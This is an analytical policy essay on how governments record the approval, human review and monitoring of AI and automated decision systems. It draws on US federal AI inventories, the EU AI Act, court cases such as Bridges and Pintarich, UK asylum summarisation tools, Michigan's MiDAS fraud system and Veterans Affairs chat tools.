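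Agencies across the government reported 110 AI uses that they presumed to be high-impact but determined were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 entries across two years' inventories and found 32 that had lost the stricter label, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. For over half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. But 85% of the uses that had carried the label before kept it, and eight others gained it.

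Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test is close to Cobbe and colleagues' broad definition of automated decision-making, and it suits judicial review better for the same reason.

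A written determination can still help a claimant. If the agency describes a score in it as only a minor input, that statement can be checked against the decision logs. If caseworkers refused 98% of the claims that the software scored as high risk and approved most of the others, a judge may doubt that the score was minor.

The AI Act similarly lets a developer conclude that a listed system is not high-risk because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task. During negotiations the European Commission tried to end the duty to register such systems, but Cooley reports that legislators kept it in a simplified form. They removed, among other fields, the short summary of why the developer considered the system not to be high-risk. The developer must still document its reasoning and show it to regulators on request, but an affected person can no longer expect to read it in the public database.

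### What American agencies have recorded

The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses, 445 of which agencies classed as high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445. The figures are self-reported and exclude the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

An entry in the inventory is weak evidence that an approval file exists. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial reconstruction of OMB's data, counts 37 high-impact uses with a completed impact assessment, 91 with one in progress and 317 with no answer. The last figure overstates the problem because agencies do not have to answer this question for systems still in development or on trial.

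Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact systems or stop using them. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies that month for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, and the replies varied. Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, after retiring four others or moving them back to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

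Two other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact: the Department of Energy did so for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency for a records management system. These may have been sensible corrections, but they also removed the duty to complete the paperwork just as it fell due. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services neither replied nor posted updated inventories, so outsiders could not tell whether they had approval files.

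The best evidence about the files comes from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which had access to them. In 2026 it examined five deployed high-impact systems that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select its workload. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that two of the five had no documented impact assessment, and that the IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance.

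The inspector general also looked for evidence that the IRS had tested the data's quality. Staff said they had checked the data and judged it fit for use, but four of the five systems had no testing documents. Managers agreed that better documentation would help, but they had not made it a priority, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Yet the data warehouse that supplied the systems had an internal web page advising users not to rely on its data instead of the source systems for operational decisions. A taxpayer's lawyer would want to know whether the approving official had read that page.

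The sample is small and comes from one agency, so the proportions do not describe the whole government. But the review shows that an agency can do the work and still be unable to prove it, and in court that may look much the same as not doing the work. The IRS now makes one senior official responsible for setting up processes to document and track its AI uses. It agreed to complete the missing assessments by November 2026.

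The inventories can also miss systems entirely. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the IRS inventory did not include all of the agency's uses of AI. The reconstruction by AI Analytics has only four high-impact entries for the whole Treasury Department, which includes the IRS. The inspector general reviewed five at the IRS alone, so at least one was apparently missing from the government-wide file or was labeled high-impact later.

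### Waivers and Homeland Security's new power

Some high-impact systems lawfully lack part of the approval file because the agency has waived a requirement. Under M-25-21, only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver, and the officer cannot delegate this power. The officer must assess the particular system and determine in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. The agency must publish a summary of the waiver with its justification.

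Such a waiver is a good approval record because it shows a court who made the decision, why and when. Agencies have rarely issued waivers. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, which had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need the waiver. Agencies seem to prefer reclassifying a system, perhaps because this requires less explanation than waiving a safeguard.

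The Department of Homeland Security's AI policy, Directive 139-08, prohibits staff from relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or the denial of government benefits. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, reports that a 2026 revision lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement of the directive, "including prohibited uses". The officer must consult other officials and document the technical and operational reasons for the waiver, which cannot override legislation, regulations or government-wide policy.

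Previously, someone arrested solely because of a facial recognition match could point to the department's own prohibition. Now the department may answer with a waiver, and the parties would then dispute whether the officer signed it before the arrest, whether it covered that use, and whether the reasons were adequate. The claimant may not know that the waiver exists. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish waivers of its own minimum practices, but that rule does not clearly cover a waiver of a departmental prohibition.

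The change may matter most for national security systems. The directive covers them but M-25-21 does not, so a system that received a waiver would not still be bound by OMB's minimum practices.

### *Bridges*: a court reads the approval papers

British judges examined the quality of approval papers in detail in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. From 2017 the force ran a trial of live facial recognition, in which cameras scanned passers-by and software compared their faces with a watchlist. If the software suggested a match, an officer looked at the two images before anyone acted. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged the force's use of the technology in a shopping street and outside a defence exhibition.

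The force had written a data protection impact assessment and an initial equality assessment. The High Court found both adequate in 2019, but the Court of Appeal disagreed.

The data protection assessment failed because it rested on a legal mistake. The judges held that the rules governing the trial left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the interference with privacy had no sufficient legal basis. The assessment discussed privacy but missed this problem. It therefore neither properly assessed the risks to people's rights nor set out measures to deal with them, both of which the Data Protection Act 2018 requires. A complete, well-organised file can fail in the same way if the people who prepare it misunderstand the law.

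The equality ground is more instructive about evidence. British public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination when they carry out their functions. This duty concerns process, and a body must meet it before and while it adopts a policy and cannot delegate it. Scientists had already found that facial recognition software could make more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities, but the force had never tried to find out whether its own software did so.

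The force relied on a witness from the manufacturer, who said the training data had roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. The company would not release the details because they were commercially confidential. The judges thought that the refusal might be understandable, but that it did not enable the force to meet its own duty. The force also relied on an officer's check of each match, which the judges did not consider enough, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

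A police witness had also reviewed the alerts from the trial. Of 188 alerts for men, 124 were false, or 66%. Of 102 alerts for women, 84 were false, or 82%. The difference could reflect bias in the software, but to establish that, the force would have needed to know how many men and women had walked past the cameras. It could not check this in live use because, as a sensible privacy safeguard, it deleted within seconds the data of everyone who did not match. Anyone approving such a system therefore has to arrange a separate test for discrimination beforehand, with volunteers or a suitable set of images.

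Bridges won this ground because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, though the court did not find that it was. The judgment is about British equality law, so it does not directly govern an American agency that ticks a box to record that an impact assessment was completed. But the judges examined the inquiries behind the document as well as checking that it existed, and an approval that rested only on a supplier's assurance would be vulnerable to the same approach.

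The court declared that the use of the system on the two dates Bridges had challenged was unlawful, but did not ban facial recognition. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory test their software for differences in accuracy by race and sex, and the results came out in 2023.

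## Recording who decided each case, the official or the system

Agencies often promise in approval papers that an official will check the software's output, and the police gave the same assurance in *Bridges*. Only the decision log can show whether anyone did that check before refusing a particular person.

The log for the delivery driver's claim, case 20718, shows a high score at 10.14 and a refusal for undeclared income at 10.25. The caseworker may have read the driver's bank statements and found money he had not declared, but the log would look the same if she had seen the score, done other work and entered the reason that usually goes with a high score.

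### What the log needs to hold

A fuller log would let a court tell which of these happened. Suppose the office had kept this one.

| What the log records | Entry for case 20718 |
|---|---|
| What the caseworker saw | A high score, with "irregular deposits" given as the main factor |
| In what order, and for how long | Score at 10.14; bank statements open from 10.16 to 10.22; refusal at 10.25 |
| What she checked | Bank statements opened; employer's letter not opened |
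| Whether she changed the output | No |
| Why | Two deposits in March, on page 3 of the statements, do not appear on the claim form |

The case-management software can record most of this while the caseworker works, so she has to type only the reason. Her reason cites a page where anyone can look for the deposits, which makes it more useful to a judge than "evidence considered", an entry that can't be checked.

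This log supports the office's case because it shows that the caseworker looked at the evidence. But if the letter she didn't open explains that the deposits were repayments for fuel, the driver's lawyer can argue that she overlooked relevant material and use the log to prove it.

A caseworker who sees a high score before reading the bank statements may look for something in them to confirm it. An office could avoid this by hiding the score until she has entered a provisional view. The log would then show her opinion before and after she saw the score, which is probably the best evidence available of how far the software influenced her.

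### Laws that require a record of the human check

Few laws require this much detail. The EU's AI Act requires a body that uses a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The developer must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.

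The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it specifies the log's contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, lists the minimum contents as the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Normally two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

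There is no such list for benefits or asylum systems, so when the duties begin to apply to them in December 2027, an office could comply with the Act's logging rule and still have no entry naming the official who decided. According to VDE, a draft international standard would have systems log human interventions and, where privacy permits, user identities.

The EU Court of Justice demanded more of human reviewers in case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). The directive at issue has national units screen air passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism or serious crime. Software compares the data with police databases and preset criteria, and a member of the unit must then review each match individually. The court noted that at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives.

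The judges held that reviewers need clear rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a matched person may actually be involved in such crimes. Reviewers must also check that the automated processing did not discriminate. The unit must document its processing, including the individual review, so that others can verify that it was lawful. Where appropriate, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result to the software's. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the assessment criteria without human intervention.

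The judgment interprets one directive and does not bind a benefits office. Its requirement for written criteria would still be worth copying, because a judge can learn little from the log entry "match rejected" unless they can compare it with the test the reviewer was supposed to apply.

Some American police forces use AI to turn body-camera recordings into draft reports. California's Senate Bill 524, signed in 2025, requires police reports to disclose when AI helped write them. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The force must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings, if any, went into the report.

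With both versions, a defence lawyer can see, for example, that the officer changed "shouted" to "threatened" in the draft's description of a suspect. The law does not require the officer to explain the change. If the two versions are identical, the officer may have found the draft accurate or may not have read it, and the signature is the only evidence of which happened. The law covers police reports, but a benefits office that uses AI to draft refusal letters could easily adopt the same rule.

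### *Pintarich* and *Haghshenas*

Courts have so far decided whether a person or a computer made a decision on much thinner evidence than this.

In the Australian case *Pintarich*, a taxpayer owed a large sum in tax and interest. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a letter that appeared to accept about A$839,000, including interest, as full settlement if he paid by the end of January. He borrowed the money and paid. The tax office then said he still owed interest because it had never decided to waive the rest. The responsible officer had entered some details into a template system that produced the letter, but had not reviewed the letter before it was sent.

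The taxpayer could not hold the tax office to what its letter said, because nobody had gone through the mental process that the majority required. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how technology has changed official decision-making. The majority's result is uncomfortable because the tax office benefited from its officer's failure to read what he was sending.

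In Canada, the Federal Court (2023) found that a person, rather than a computer program, had decided a work permit application. Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, had applied in a category for entrepreneurs. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused the application in March 2022 because the officer was not satisfied that Haghshenas would leave Canada at the end of his stay. Haghshenas argued that Chinook, a program that immigration officers use to process applications, had made the decision.

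Justice Brown agreed that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input. But the evidence was that the decision "was made by a Visa Officer and not by software", according to the judgment as quoted by BC Injury Law, a legal blog. CILA, a Canadian immigration lawyers' association, reports that he called the use of AI "irrelevant" because an officer had made the decision and the court's job was to review its fairness and reasonableness.

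CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision making* notes that nobody briefed the court on how Chinook works and that the government did not rebut the applicant's claims about it. Chinook may not be AI. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* reports the immigration department's position that the program displays case information in a more convenient form, contains no decision-making algorithms and makes no recommendations. IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing from the department, adds that using Chinook does not make officers' reviews less thorough, but an applicant would find it hard to test that statement. In *Mehrara*, a 2024 case about refused study permits and visas, the Federal Court considered how much applicants may learn about the use of such a tool. Administrative Law Matters'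 *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* sums up the answer as "not much at all".

The Australian government won *Pintarich* because its officer had not made a decision, and the Canadian government won *Haghshenas* because its officer had made one. Neither outcome depended on a detailed record of what the officer had looked at. *Haghshenas* probably does not protect an officer who adopts a program's output without reading the file, because doing so could make the decision unreasonable or unfair on the ordinary grounds of judicial review. But an applicant needs evidence to make that argument, and the government holds most of it.

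### The Home Office's asylum tools

The UK Home Office uses two AI tools that write text for the caseworkers who decide asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises claimants' interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search uses the department's policy notes to answer caseworkers' questions about conditions in a claimant's country.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small pilots that ran between May and December 2024. Caseworkers with the summarisation tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average than a comparison group. Those with the search tool saved 37 minutes per case. The department sampled decisions from both pilots and found their quality was about the same with and without the tools.

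Before caseworkers saw any summaries, specialists checked them for accuracy and removed 9% because of errors or missing information. The finding on decision quality therefore applies only to summaries that passed this check, not to how caseworkers would handle flawed ones. Even with the flawed summaries removed, 23% of the 26 users who answered the survey, about six people, were not fully confident in the information. The summaries also did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple.

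In March 2026 the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, published a legal opinion it had commissioned, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. The lawyers argued that both asylum tools create new text and so filter what officials see, but asylum law requires officials to consider everything material. They doubted that caseworkers could save so much time and still read all the originals, and saw a significant risk that officials who relied on the summaries would miss relevant evidence. They also thought it was probably unlawful that claimants did not know about the tools. They called for clear guidance, technical measures that make caseworkers view the source material, and an audit trail of each step.

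In April 2026, just after the summarisation tool went live, a minister said in answer to a parliamentary question that officials cannot use it to decide a claim and must read all the evidence before deciding (Norris, *Asylum*, 2026). The department's quality assurance includes checking whether they considered every document. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the Home Office repeated in October that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation.

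In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers do not have to check the AI's text against its source. This is compatible with the minister's answer, since a caseworker can read the whole transcript without comparing it with the summary.

The time saving is harder to interpret. If 23 minutes was 32% of the total, reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. That is too strong, because people can read faster once they know the outline, and the tool is partly meant to refresh a caseworker's memory. But the pilot relied on caseworkers' own reports, so it cannot show how much of each transcript they read. A log of the pages they opened would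 do much to settle the dispute.

The results since the launch are worse than the pilot's. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed the initial assessment, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Of the 56 that went to a second stage, 30 failed. The specialists may have used a different standard from the pilot's, so the 22% is not strictly comparable with the pilot's 9%. Illingworth found that the marking form scores whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail because of a low score on that point.

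The 203 summaries were about 0.3% of the estimated 70,000 cases in those months. In the pilot, every summary passed through a specialist before it reached the caseworker. Now the caseworker is usually the only person who can notice an error. Claimants could also catch errors, but Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on a six-month investigation, found that the Home Office still does not tell them when it uses the tools. Claimants who do not know that a summary exists are unlikely to ask for it.

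The Home Office has had trouble with simpler records too. For *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the borders and immigration inspectorate examined 102 case files and found that officials had handled 11 of them under a streamlined process, although the department had told inspectors it was not using one. Many of the 11 had no minute explaining the decision. The Home Office replied that its casework system had held the reasons on a "task card" instead of in a separate minute, and that it has since ended the practice. If so, the inspectors missed the reasons, and a claimant's lawyer could have missed them too.

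Inspectors also found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. Of 252 decision-makers surveyed, 38 said that in interviews or decisions they had used AI tools other than the department's two. US officials who cancelled humanities grants also used ChatGPT. A log built into an approved tool won't record such use, so the decision form should have a field where officials list any other software they consulted.

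### What override rates and review times can prove

An office with thousands of decision logs can calculate how often its caseworkers depart from the software's output. A low override rate may be a sign of automation bias, or it may only mean that the software is usually right.

Suppose caseworkers in each of two offices review 1,000 high scores and reject 20, an override rate of 2%. An independent recheck finds 25 wrong scores in the first office and 200 in the second. The caseworkers caught 18 in each office, which is 72% of the errors in the first and 9% in the second. The override rate doesn't show this difference, so an office that wants to prove its human check works must also have someone recheck a random sample of cases without seeing the original result.

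Experiments do not support assuming that officials automatically defer to algorithms. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch studies in which a total of 2,854 participants used predicted performance scores to help decide whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants were no more likely to follow a score when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a human expert. In the study of civil servants, they were less likely to follow the algorithm, perhaps because a scandal over the Dutch tax authority's use of one had just been in the news.

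Other research, mostly from fields such as aviation and healthcare, has found automation bias fairly robust. It seems more likely when people are overloaded or when the output is hard to verify, such as a summary, without page references, of a 50-page transcript. Kazim and Tomlinson conclude that automation bias could arise in government, but a court cannot presume it from the mere presence of software.

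A high override rate can also be a cause for concern. In one of the Dutch studies, participants were more likely to rely on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. Kazim and Tomlinson cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode a risk tool in favour of harsher conditions more often for black defendants than for similar white ones. An office should therefore break its overrides down by group and by whether they favoured the person. Caseworkers who override mostly to refuse people the software would have cleared are exercising judgment, but may be doing so unlawfully.

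Review times are better evidence that an official did not check a case carefully than that they did. Nobody can read a 50-page transcript in 90 seconds, so a log showing that interval is strong evidence that the official did not read it for that decision. An interval of an hour is much weaker evidence of a careful check, because the file may have been open while the official was away from the desk. Page-by-page logs are better evidence of reading, but they still don't prove that the check was careful.

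Even a very short interval is hard to interpret without knowing what the timestamps record. Mario Bellissimo, a Canadian immigration lawyer, told Daily Hive about a case in which the refusal reasons had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application, which raised doubts about whether anyone had reviewed it. The immigration department replied that AI makes no final decisions and that its tools do not refuse applications or recommend refusal. An officer may also have read the file earlier, and the system may have stamped everything when it saved the result. The log could confirm or rule this out only if it separately recorded when the file was opened.

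Kazim and Tomlinson expect automation bias to appear more clearly in patterns across many cases than in officials' admissions. They warn, however, that governments may not collect the data needed to find these patterns, may collect it in too little detail, or may not publish it. A claimant who can show that the official missed a particular document does not need this data, because the omission is a ground of challenge whatever caused it. This is another reason to log which documents the official opened.

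### Whether the log creates a scapegoat

All this detail concerns the person at the end of the process, who may be blamed unfairly as a result. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system often takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

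One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators believed the valve had closed because of a light on the control panel, but the light indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts blamed operator error. An accurate record of what the panel showed makes the operators' mistake much easier to understand and directs attention to whoever designed the panel.

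If the benefits office's log contains only the caseworker's name and her refusal, the office can present the driver's case as one employee's carelessness. The log should also record how many claims she had to decide that day, what target her manager had set, and what the screen showed her about the score's reliability. It should include whether she had been trained to reject a high score, and whether she could do so herself or needed a supervisor's permission. A judge may then conclude that the fault lay in how the office organised the work.

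The asylum inspection shows that a record naming only the official who decided a case can leave out the pressure that official was under. About 84% of the decision-makers surveyed told inspectors that senior managers prioritised quantity, and 2% said quality, according to Tuckett. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, when no core unit was meeting its quality target. They maintained that staff could achieve the targets, and a time-and-motion study later supported the increase. Meanwhile, 311 decision-makers were on performance management plans. If one of them relied on a faulty summary to save half an hour, the productivity target would partly explain why.

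Decision-makers also typically left the role after about 11 months, so the official may have gone by the time a case reaches court. The court will then have to rely on what the office recorded at the time to establish how busy the official was in the week of the decision.

Staff shortages may make the human check even more of a formality. An IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left too few people (FedScoop, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If an agency keeps logging an official's name on decisions the official no longer has time to review, it puts that official in the position Elish described.

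The driver sues the office, not the caseworker, but the caseworker's manager can still discipline her. The office also has a reason not to record workload, because a log showing that she had four minutes per claim could help prove that the refusal was unlawful. Elish's objection can therefore be answered only if a law or court order makes offices record workload, or if they choose to record it despite the legal risk. A field where the caseworker can note that she had no time to open the employer's letter would also help, but she will use it only if she trusts her manager not to hold it against her.

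## Recording who monitored the system and what they saw

The delivery driver's lawyer could read the whole decision log for case 20718 without learning that the office was refusing unusually many claims that month. Somebody monitoring the system would have to count refusals across cases to see that, and a court can use the results only if the office keeps them.

For the alert that came three weeks before the office suspended the software, the monitoring record might look like this.

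| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of scored claims refused each week |
| Threshold, fixed before launch | 23.1% |
| Recipient | The monitoring analyst, by name |
| Alert | End of week 5: 360 of 1,500 claims refused (24%) |
| Acknowledgement | Analyst opened the alert on the Monday of week 6 |
| Decision to act or not | No entry until the suspension |

The office has to choose the measure and the threshold before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could pick a threshold that the results do not reach. Approval A-17 would have been a good place to record the measure and threshold, since the director signed it a week before the launch.

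### Calculating the threshold

Refusal rates go up and down by chance even when nothing is wrong, so the office needs to know how large a rise chance could explain. Suppose it normally refuses 20% of claims. Statisticians measure chance variation with the standard error, which for a proportion *p* of *n* claims is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For 1,500 claims a week, this gives:

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,500) ≈ 0.0103, or 1.03 percentage points

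The office sets its alert three standard errors above the normal refusal rate of 20%, at 20 + (3 × 1.03), or about 23.1%. Caseworkers refuse about 300 claims in a normal week, and the alert goes off at 347. In week 5 they refused 360, nearly four standard errors above normal.

A threshold of three standard errors, here 23.1%, is a common convention, but the office could choose another. If nothing were wrong, chance alone would push the rate over 23.1% about once in 14 years. A threshold of two standard errors, about 22.1%, would catch smaller faults but produce a false alarm roughly every 44 weeks. One false alarm a year is tolerable, but an office that tracked 50 measures at this lower threshold would get about one a week, and its analysts might stop reading the alarms.

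The formula also assumes that claims are independent and that similar people apply each week. If a warehouse closes and its former staff all make the same mistake on the form, refusals may rise even though the software is working properly. An alert is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove a fault.

### What a refusal rate misses

Errors can cancel out in a refusal rate. If a fault leads caseworkers to refuse 60 people who qualify and pay 60 who do not, the rate stays at 20% even though 120 decisions are wrong.

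A fault can also affect only one group. Suppose 75 of the week's 1,500 claimants are delivery drivers, and their refusal rate triples from 20% to 60%. Caseworkers refuse 45 drivers instead of 15, which raises the overall rate only to 22%, so there is no alert. A separate threshold for drivers would catch this. With only 75 claims, the standard error is about 4.6 points, which puts the threshold near 34%, so the office would miss a rise to 30% in any single week. Pooling four weeks of drivers' claims lowers the threshold to about 27% and would reveal the smaller rise, but with a month's delay.

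The measure is worst at detecting faults that were there from the start. If the office treats the software's first few weeks as "normal", the baseline will include the fault. As with override rates, the remedy is a blind recheck of a random sample. This measures errors directly, but it takes staff time, and a small sample may contain no drivers.

### Monitoring duties in the AI Act and M-25-21

The EU's AI Act requires both the supplier of a high-risk system and its user, called the deployer, to monitor it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, a deployer such as a benefits office must monitor the system on the basis of the supplier's instructions. If those instructions never mention occupations, the office could follow them and still miss a problem affecting drivers. If the office has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must tell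 the supplier and the regulator and suspend use. This duty seems to arise once the office has the evidence, even if nobody there draws the right conclusion from it, so a dated alert could show when the duty began.

The supplier, which the Act calls the provider, has a broader task. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires it to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. A supplier with twenty councils as customers might notice a problem with delivery drivers that no single council has enough cases to detect. VDE explains that the automatic logs the Act requires are meant to support both kinds of monitoring. The supplier must also write a monitoring plan, and the European Commission must publish guidance and a template for it by 2 September 2027. Neither article sets a threshold or specifies which official must receive an alert.

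For a benefits system, the deployer's duty starts in December 2027 with the Act's other postponed rules, but legislators did not postpone the supplier's duty. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the supplier's duty as having applied since 2 August 2026 to suppliers of high-risk AI in certain regulated products. But as with registration, this duty may have little effect until the classification rules apply.

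In the United States, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI and have people review it periodically, "where feasible", to identify harm to its performance or security, including possible breaches of privacy and civil rights law. The monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data or the setting where staff use it. This covers drift and would also cover a contractor rewriting the instructions without telling anyone. The agency must keep proper documentation and, where possible, make the evaluation traceable. As in Europe, the agency chooses the measure and the threshold.

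The memo also states that it creates no rights or obligations for the public. A claimant therefore probably cannot win just by proving that an agency skipped its monitoring. The claimant would have to connect that failure to an ordinary ground of review, such as the agency overlooking an important aspect of the problem.

Few agencies have reported that their monitoring is in place. Of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, AI Analytics counts 40 with monitoring established, 87 with monitoring in progress and 318 with no answer, many of them not yet in full use. NASA had still not finished its monitoring protocols or its independent review in April 2026, according to FedScoop.

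### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to make automated fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The state measured the error rate of these findings only after it had stopped making them.

Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reconstructed the process from court documents and interviews with lawyers. The software searched employers' and claimants' records and flagged possible fraud. It then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's mailbox on the benefits website, which the claimant might have had no reason to check. Claimants who missed the ten-day deadline might next receive a letter charging them with fraud. After a 30-day appeal period, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. The agency later acknowledged that most cases had been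 processed without any human review.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud. Associated Press (2017) reports that Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, had requested the review, so it was not part of routine monitoring. The figures came out in December 2016, sixteen months after the automatic findings ended, and Levin called for a review of the remaining cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In January 2017 the state moved the head of the agency to another job.

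The 93% figure covers only some of the agency's fraud findings. In a further review, the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings, or 47.5%, by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By August it had reviewed more than 62,000 cases of people who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. It reversed about 44,000, or 70%, and was refunding $20.8 million (WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017)).

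A rule that averaged wages over a quarter caused 72% of the reversals reported in May. Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first eight weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other five. Averaging spreads her pay across all thirteen weeks at $400 a week, so she seems to have been earning while she claimed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The unemployment agency then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to get. Some reversals may therefore mean only that the agency could not prove fraud.

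According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, the system also had a major problem importing records, so it often accused people without all the information it needed. This became known because the *Detroit Free Press* obtained records under the state's freedom of information law.

An alert for sudden changes might well have missed both faults if they were there from the beginning. A random recheck would almost certainly have exposed them. If 93% of findings were wrong, an official who rechecked 50 in the first month would, on average, have found about 46 mistakes.

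It is harder to establish when the agency knew. Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015), published in August, the month the automatic findings stopped, reported a growing number of critics while officials were still saying that the system saved money and rooted out fraud. The article proves that there were public warnings by then. To show that officials knew in 2014, a claimant would need the agency's error counts or complaint records from that year, with the names of the people who received them.

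The people MiDAS accused went to court. The University of Michigan STPP (2024), a public policy programme, reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and that they waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### AI-written notes in veterans' medical records

To calculate an error rate, an analyst must first identify the cases in which the software was used. The US Department of Veterans Affairs cannot identify which medical records its staff wrote with AI chat tools, according to its inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

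The department gives staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, that they may use with patient information. Inspectors reviewed 135 prompts that staff had shared with colleagues and classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. Nothing in a patient's record marks a note as AI-written, so the department does not know how many such notes exist or which ones to recheck.

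Inspectors also searched the system where staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is poor evidence that the tools are safe, because the reporting form had no category for AI. An official at the department's patient safety centre also told inspectors that a manager might file a report according to what happened to the patient without identifying the tool's role. The centre had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the form's list of causes, but had received no formal decision. In an outside study that the inspectors cite, AI-written clinical notes had a hallucination rate of 1.5%, and 44% of the hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them. The department's tools may do better or worse, but their error rate is unlikely to be zero.

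The department did monitor a similar product, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts the notes. It had classed that product as high-impact, a label that requires safeguards. It had not classed the chat tools as high-impact, so M-25-21's monitoring duty did not apply to them. Its AI leaders compared using the chat tools to using a search engine. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool writes new text that can go into a patient's record.

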